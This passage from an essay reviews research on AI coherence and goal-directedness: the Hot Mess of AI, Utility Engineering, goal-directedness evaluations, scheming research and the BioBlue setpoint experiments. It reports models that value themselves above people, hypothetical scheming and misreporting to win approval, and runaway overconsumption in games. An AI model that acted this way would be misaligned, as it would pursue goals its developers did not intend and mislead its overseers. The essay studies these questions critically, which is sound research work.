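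The clearest finding is that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder tasks take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split attempts at the same task into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts varied substantially more. Task difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, more of the possible answers can probably be defended with a long argument than with a short one, so the pattern may partly reflect the questions rather than the models.

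The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. On easy questions variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions bias tended to fall faster, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to that point and, as on the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it over a long series of steps.

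When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size and the bias stayed the same. A system that acts in the world often can't use this remedy, because it can't average several attempts at an action such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They wrote in an online summary that incoherence increasingly dominates as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer.

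The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this reads far too much into the measure. It argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence on general knowledge fell with model size for four of the five groups of questions. The post points out that a tiny error can consist almost entirely of variance, and that a broken program that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The table above supports this.

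A reply in the comments, written on behalf of the paper, accepted part of this criticism. It said that "coherence" was a confusing word for what the experiments measured, whether a model makes the same error across separate attempts. The experiments did not study whether a model's errors within one attempt follow a pattern. The reply also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for very advanced systems.

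The post's most important objection is that consistent errors can come from a lack of ability. The small networks did badly at finding the lowest point because they lacked the ability, and nobody would suggest that they were pursuing a different goal. Similarly, Alexander's blue-shooting robot shoots at the hologram every time, although it has no goal at all.

Variable behaviour does not rule out a goal either. A thief who tries a different door every night wants the same thing each time, but his behaviour would look very incoherent if we recorded only which door he tried. Whether researchers can learn anything about goals by separating bias from variance therefore depends on what they record.

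Hägele and colleagues also argue, on more theoretical grounds, that almost none of the ways a complicated system could change over time amount to steadily optimising one thing, so we should not expect AI systems to do so without considerable effort. The forum post replies that almost none of those ways amount to writing grammatical English either, yet training produces systems that write it. This is a good reply because developers put a lot of effort into making systems that complete long tasks.

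Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe training had not rewarded the models for anything else. They worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, bias will come to dominate as models improve.

### Preferences that fit one ranking

A year earlier, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that language models become more coherent as they grow. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as having no preference.

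To turn the answers into utilities, they gave each outcome x an average utility, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), and chose the values that best fitted the rule

probability of preferring x to y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average of 2, y has an average of 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

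Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of the sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The largest models had them in fewer than 1 percent. Larger models also chose more decisively. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, and they describe some of the values as disturbing. They report, for example, cases in which a model valued itself above people.

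Such a low rate of circles is good evidence that the answers follow some order, but that order need not be a set of goals. A program that ranked the 500 descriptions by how pleasant they sounded would produce no circles, even though it would not be trying to bring about anything they describe.

Critics also object that the questions show only how a model answers by default. The model might rank the outcomes differently after a long conversation or when asked to play a different character. If so, the ranking would depend on the situation as much as on the model.

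Forced choices are also a poor test of whether preferences are complete. Someone who could not compare two options would still have to answer "A" or "B", and if she chose each equally often, the method would treat her as indifferent. Thornley's test with the egg and the extra dollar should work on a language model too. If the model chooses two outcomes equally often, a researcher could slightly improve one of them and see whether the model now reliably prefers it.

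*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, and *The Hot Mess of AI* mostly measured different things, although the first study's findings seem to contradict the idea that larger models are incoherent. *Utility Engineering* tested whether short answers about preferences fit a single ranking, with no answer counting as wrong. *The Hot Mess of AI* measured how a model's mistakes vary, mostly on tasks with a correct answer. Both findings can be true of the same model, just as someone with settled tastes may get a different total each time she adds up a long column of figures.

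The studies are most directly comparable on questions about a model's own future. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, its answer changed on almost every attempt, one of the most variable examples they found. They count this as incoherence, but Mazeika and colleagues' method would probably record it as near-indifference, which is compatible with a coherent utility function.

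Mazeika and colleagues expect more capable systems to have values that guide their behaviour, while Hägele and colleagues expect them to fail in ways that serve no stable goal. To decide between these views, researchers could record how a model ranks outcomes, then repeatedly give it long tasks in which it could bring some of those outcomes about. If its departures from instructions usually led to outcomes it had ranked highly, the ranking would be helping to guide its behaviour. If they showed no such pattern, the ranking would describe little more than how the model answers questionnaires.

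### Ability that a model does not use

A model can also fall short because it does not use the abilities it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests for this. It defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities towards a given goal, and argues that success at a task is better evidence of capability than of goal-directedness. The test addresses the objection that consistent errors may come from inability, because it takes into account what the model can do.

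Suppose a model building a tower has to choose the taller of two blocks. When its only job is to measure blocks, it measures well enough to choose correctly 90 percent of the time, but while building it chooses correctly only 70 percent of the time. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time, so the model achieves half of the improvement over guessing that its measuring ability allows.

Across four main tasks, most models were not fully goal-directed in this sense. That result fits poorly with the idea that language models relentlessly pursue whatever goal they have. But the goals in these tasks came from a user, and a model might pursue those half-heartedly because it had another goal or because it had none. Combining several steps may also be a separate ability, which tests of the individual steps would miss. In that case, the model in the example might be trying as hard as it could.

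A low score is not necessarily a fault. The paper points out that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness, because they forbid some means regardless of the goal. A person who won't lie to win a contract, for example, is not using all her abilities to pursue that goal.

Success can be equally hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system might behave well as a means to a different goal. It therefore calls for evidence about a system's internals as well as its behaviour. Alice's call at the poker table posed the same problem, because two opposite aims led to the same action.

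### Reading intentions into transcripts

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying on what a language model writes to settle whether it pursues goals, even when the text sounds like a report of intentions. The paper compares research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach human language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. It urges researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

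The warning is sound and applies to any explanation that appeals to a deeper goal. The side module in Alexander's robot produced thoughtful explanations of why the robot fired at blue things, and all of them were false. A language model is trained on many stories in which people explain their motives, so it could write a convincing explanation of its behaviour whether or not that explanation had any connection with what the model did.

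A system may still have hidden goals even if researchers described its behaviour carelessly, so their carelessness is not evidence that it is harmless. A striking transcript cannot establish such a goal, just as a few striking sequences of signs could not establish grammar, but it can suggest a hypothesis to test in the way experimenters test rats. If a model seems to have misreported a result to win approval, researchers can run the task many times, both when misreporting could win approval and when it could not, and compare how often the model misreports. If the rates are the same, the desire for approval does not explain the misreporting, even if the transcripts often mention it.

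### Giving an agent needs that can be met

Some researchers hope to avoid dangerous goals by designing agents whose needs have limits. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible always has a reason to get more, whereas an agent with a setpoint, or target amount, has a reason to stop there because too much is as bad for it as too little. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) stresses that increasing such a quantity without limit would harm the agent's own objective as well as other things that people care about.

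They recommend diminishing returns for goals without a natural limit. In one of their tests, the reward for collecting a resource is the increase in the logarithm, to base 1.01, of the total collected. Going from 100 units to 110 earns a reward of about 9.6, while going from 1,000 to 1,010 earns about 1. An agent that already has 1,000 units of one resource and 100 of another should therefore collect the scarcer one.

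Diminishing returns encourage balance, but only a target sets a level beyond which more is worse. With diminishing returns of this kind, doubling the stock is worth about 70 points whether the agent goes from 100 units to 200 or from a million to two million. An agent that could easily double its stock would therefore have a reason to keep doing so forever.

Even a target leaves a problem, because it limits how much of something an agent wants but not how certain the agent wants to be of having it. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it has exactly 100 units of food tonight and 0 otherwise. It has the food, but there is a 10 percent chance that it has miscounted. Each recount halves the chance of a mistake, so the first raises its expected score by 0.05, the second by 0.025 and the third by 0.0125. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent that loses nothing by recounting will never stop. The same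 agent might also build fences and stockpile tools to protect its 100 units, even though it doesn't want more food.

But if each recount takes away 0.01, the agent stops after three, because the fourth would be worth only 0.00625. Other needs can limit a drive in the same way. An animal that spends the afternoon guarding its food gets thirsty, so its thirst limits how much it guards. This is an advantage of having several drives, but only while they compete. Money or computing power could help an agent meet all its needs at once, and then every drive, however modest, would be a reason to acquire more. Designers would have to limit the resources and effort an agent uses as well as what it aims at.

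### Two needs in a language model

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models can follow limited goals described to them. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which by then were no longer among the most capable. Each model played four simple text games, with ten runs per game and 100 turns per run. On every turn, the model received the rules, the current levels, its separate rewards and the full history of the run, and output one or two numbers.

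In the simplest game about needs, the model had to keep one level near a target of 100 by choosing how much to consume. The level also rose or fell at random. The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed. If the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference, so it lost 110 points on each turn the level was at 111. Both models mostly managed this well.

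The next game had two such levels, which did not affect each other. Some runs went well throughout, but in others the model did well for a while and then drove one level far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for 41 turns, then consumed more and more of the second resource and finished with that level 227 units too high.

In another run, the model added 5 to its consumption nearly every time, from 15 to 20 to 25, until it consumed 325 units in a single turn. That turn earned it 325 points and a penalty of more than 100,000. The second level ended about 11,000 units above its target. The model kept the first level within 10 units of its target throughout the published extracts from both runs, so it had not simply lost track of the game.

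In a third game, the models allocated up to 10 units a turn between two resources with diminishing returns, and they lost points if the two totals drifted apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a mixture, but from the 11th turn it put everything into the first resource. It ended with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. Ten more units of the second would have added about 6.3 points, compared with 0.9 for ten more of the first, and the penalty for imbalance was 460 points a turn. A hint about the need for balance improved the results, but some runs still failed in the same way.

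Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the failures resemble those of a runaway optimiser and are not just a loss of coherence. Their extracts are striking, but they picked them by hand and report no overall failure rates, leaving readers to work these out from the published logs. The extracts show that these models sometimes fail this way, but not how often, so Summerfield and colleagues' warning about anecdotes applies to this study too.

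The rewards also make it hard to see the model as maximising anything in the game. A model maximising points would have stopped consuming, since the penalty was hundreds of times larger than the gain. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several other explanations, including that the model falls back on a general habit of maximising, that its training rewarded simple sums of objectives, and that it starts to imitate its own earlier replies. The steady increase by 5 looks most like imitation, because the easiest continuation of 15, 20, 25 is 30.

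A simple test of this would be to repeat the games without showing the model its earlier replies. It doesn't need them, since the current levels are enough to choose a good action. The runaway consumption should disappear if the model has been imitating itself, and continue if it has a habit of maximising.

*BioBlue* and *The Hot Mess of AI* conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Within one run, the errors in *BioBlue* are highly consistent, and the model looks as if it is pursuing a single goal. Across runs, the same model may overconsume a different resource, start doing so at a different turn or make no serious mistake. Under a measure that compares separate attempts, much of this difference would be variance. A system can therefore be unpredictable from one attempt to the next and still err consistently once it starts to go wrong, so failures that vary between attempts are not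 necessarily brief or mild.

These games provide little evidence about whether it is a good idea to build agents with limited drives, because the models only read about such drives in their instructions and did not have them. Yoshida and colleagues' simulated creature, by contrast, learned all its behaviour from a reward determined by the deviation from a setpoint. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training language models with rewards that have targets or diminishing returns. A useful test would be to train two copies of one model, one with rewards of this kind and one with simple sums, and have both play the same games for several hundred turns.
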